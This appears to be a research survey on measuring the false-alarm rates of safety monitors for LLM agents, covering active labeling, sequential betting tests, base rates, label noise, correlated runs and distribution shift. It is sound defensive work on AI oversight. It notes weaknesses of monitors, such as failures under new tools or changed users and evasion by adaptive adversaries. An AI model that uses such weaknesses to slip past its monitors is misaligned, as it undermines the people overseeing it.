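Labeling is often the expensive part of an evaluation, so it helps to choose which examples to label. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate a language model's average loss on a fixed pool of $N$ examples, and lets the evaluator stop as soon as the interval around the estimate is narrow enough.

A smaller model first predicts the loss on every example. In each round, the software picks an unlabelled example $i$ with probability $q_i$, preferring examples where the prediction is likely to be wrong, and obtains the true loss $\ell_i$. With $\tilde\ell_i$ for the predicted loss, it computes

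$$\hat S=\frac{\text{losses known before this round}+\text{predicted losses of all the others}}{N}+\frac{\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i}{N\,q_i} .$$

The first fraction is wrong by the total prediction error on the unlabelled examples, divided by $N$, and the second corrects this on average. On average over the choice of $i$, each example contributes its error with weight $q_i\times1/(Nq_i)=1/N$, so the preference for certain examples cancels. Given the past, $\hat S$ therefore has the right mean however bad the predictions are, and a gambler can bet on it against every candidate value of the average loss.

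In a synthetic test with a permitted error of 5%, *CELEUS* missed the true value in 2.1% of trials, while an earlier method called Cer-Eval had missed it in 16.1% when it stopped. Cer-Eval uses the same labels to group the examples and to compute its intervals, which its guarantee does not cover.

On three benchmarks, the method needed between 3,156 and 5,840 labels for an interval 5 percentage points wide, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard betting method with uniform sampling. Much of the saving does not depend on predictions, since a version that uses no smaller model, picks examples at random and keeps the losses already known still saved 37% to 46%.

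The pools in these experiments contained between 68,000 and 128,000 examples, and most evaluations of monitors are much smaller. Because a pool is only a sample of the outputs the model could produce, the method adds a margin that depends on $N$. With the experiments' settings and fewer than about 3,500 examples, this margin alone takes up the full 5 points for a mid-range loss, even if the evaluator labels every example.

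Another obstacle for monitors is that the method estimates an average over the whole pool, such as the share of runs that are both safe and flagged. The false-alarm rate is that share divided by the share of safe runs, so an evaluator who does not yet know which runs are safe needs to bound both shares.

Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compares policies for using a language model under a time limit, such as answering at once, sampling several answers, or abstaining when unsure. A policy earns credit for a correct answer before the deadline. The method replays stored outputs of Qwen2.5 models so that all policies face the same prompts. An e-process accumulates evidence, prompt by prompt, about the difference between two policies.

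The apparent leader varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the threshold of 20. The largest e-value was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two policies differed on only three of 120 prompts. With bets at even odds, an e-value starting at 1 can at most double with each such prompt, so three prompts could raise it only to 8, and passing 20 would take five. The full grid has 72 comparisons (six pairs of policies, four tasks and three deadlines). To limit the chance of any false claim among them to 5%, the threshold has to rise to $72\times20=1{,}440$.

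An evaluator can compare two monitors in the same way, by replaying the same safe runs through both and betting only on the runs that exactly one of them flags. The evaluator should choose the pair before seeing the results. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) acknowledges choosing its own pair of models after inspecting the full ranking, and recommends naming the systems beforehand or confirming the result on held-out data. Replay cannot show how a run would have continued if an alarm had interrupted it.

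### How many of the alarms are false

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare unsafe runs are, so even a well-measured false-alarm rate is not enough to determine it. If 1% of 10,000 runs are unsafe, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power flags 80 unsafe runs and 495 safe ones, so 86% of its alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. A fixed test requires 370 safe runs with no alarms to show a rate that low, compared with 59 to show a rate of 5%.

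Test sets hide this problem because they contain too many unsafe runs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of monitors that read an agent's record of tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors of their own, each of which scores a finished run once. One had an AUROC of 0.88. At the threshold fixed during training, it flagged 77.1% of attacked runs and 19.2% of safe ones. If 2% of runs were attacked, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

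The false-alarm rate also depended on which safe runs were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary safe runs but 38.7% of those designed to be difficult. A report of a false-alarm rate should therefore describe the safe runs used to measure it.

The same monitoring prompt can catch attacks at similar rates on two models but raise far more false alarms on one of them. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal, on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs are hijacked, about 10% of the alarms are correct with Llama and 32% with Claude.

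*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* tries to rank alarms for review so that the likely false ones come first. For each monitor, the auditor has 40 runs that raised no alarm and that people have verified as safe, along with a set of unlabeled alarms. A ranking model learns from the safe runs which alarms resemble them. Safe runs that raised no alarm differ systematically from safe runs that did, and much of the method adjusts for that difference.

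The test set held 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. When the method ordered them, about 23 of the first 27 were false on average. A random order would give about 13, and ordering by the monitors' own scores gave 12, so those scores did not help identify false alarms. On a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, the method found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of the queue, compared with 66 for the best single model among the older methods.

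Such a queue saves reviewers' time but does not measure the share of alarms that are false, because the alarms at the front are not representative. Measuring that share requires a random sample of alarms. Even reviewing every alarm would not give the false-alarm rate, which also depends on how many safe runs raised no alarm. The share of false alarms found in a benchmark does not apply to deployment either, because it depends on how many runs are unsafe. If half of a benchmark's runs were unsafe and 47% of a monitor's alarms were false, then at the same error rates about 99% of its alarms would be false in a deployment where 1% of runs were unsafe.

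### What can spoil the measurement

All the sample sizes above assume independent runs, but evaluators often repeat each task to save effort. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), for example, collects about 2,000 trials from 200 test items with ten attempts at each. In an extreme case, a monitor raises an alarm on every attempt at 5% of tasks and on none at the others. With ten attempts per task, 59 runs cover only six tasks, and the monitor passes the fixed test with probability $0.95^6=74\%$. Betting doesn't help, because if the first attempt at a task raises no alarm, the later ones won't either, so the bets are no longer fair. The test martingale would certify a monitor with a false-alarm rate barely above 5% at least 66% of the time.

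A cautious evaluator counts tasks rather than attempts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false signals among 20 components of a system without faults, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the components into 54 smaller units also gives no signals and lowers the bound to 5.4%, but the paper treats that count as only descriptive. Abbasi and colleagues group the AgentDojo runs into 117 clusters by task and resample whole clusters to compute margins of error.

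Wrong labels can raise or lower the measured false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 3%, but 2% of the runs labelled safe are really unsafe and the monitor flags 80% of those, the measured rate is about 4.5%. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous. If the true rate is 5%, and a judge model makes the same mistakes as the monitor and relabels half of the falsely flagged runs as unsafe, the measured rate drops to 2.6%. It also drops if people check the labels of flagged runs only and label the doubtful ones unsafe.

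Judges can also fail completely. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B whether agents had succeeded in 660 customer-service runs, 64 of which were real successes according to the final state of the database. It called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence in that verdict ranked the runs no better than chance. Human labels are also imperfect. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), annotators who rated agents' behaviour from 0 to 5 had an average agreement coefficient of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) corrects a judge's scores using human audits of some cases, each selected with a known probability. Its confidence sequences remain valid when earlier results influence which cases it selects, but the correction depends on the auditors' accuracy.

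A certificate for short runs, like a calibrated threshold, does not cover long ones. Changing the model can lengthen the runs even if the tasks stay the same. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same 361 computer tasks to a weaker agent, the total number of steps rose from 6,883 to 19,128, and the average per task rose from 19 to 53.

New tools can raise the false-alarm rate more than extra steps do. To simulate new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from detectors that had learned to rely on them. One detector, a recurrent network, then flagged 73.7% of safe runs, up from 4.5%. The network had never seen an unknown tool in training, so its response to one was arbitrary. When they also hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the share of safe runs it flagged stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

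A change of users can also make a monitor less effective. In Naagarajan and Streif's experiments, a language model played the customer. When an open model replaced GPT-4o in that role, a text-based monitor did almost no better than chance at telling failures from successes (its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547). The monitor that read the agent's internal activations did about as well as before.

After any such change, the old measurement no longer applies to the current policy or population, and the evaluator has to repeat it with new safe runs. Between evaluations, an operator can track the share of all runs that raise an alarm, which requires no labels. If at most 1% of runs are unsafe, the false-alarm rate cannot be higher than that share divided by 0.99. In the example with 575 alarms in 10,000 runs, this gives an upper bound of 5.8%, close to the true 5%, though the operator should allow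 for sampling error and for repeated looks at this number too. A bound on false alarms does not guarantee that the system will detect an adversary who adapts to the monitor.
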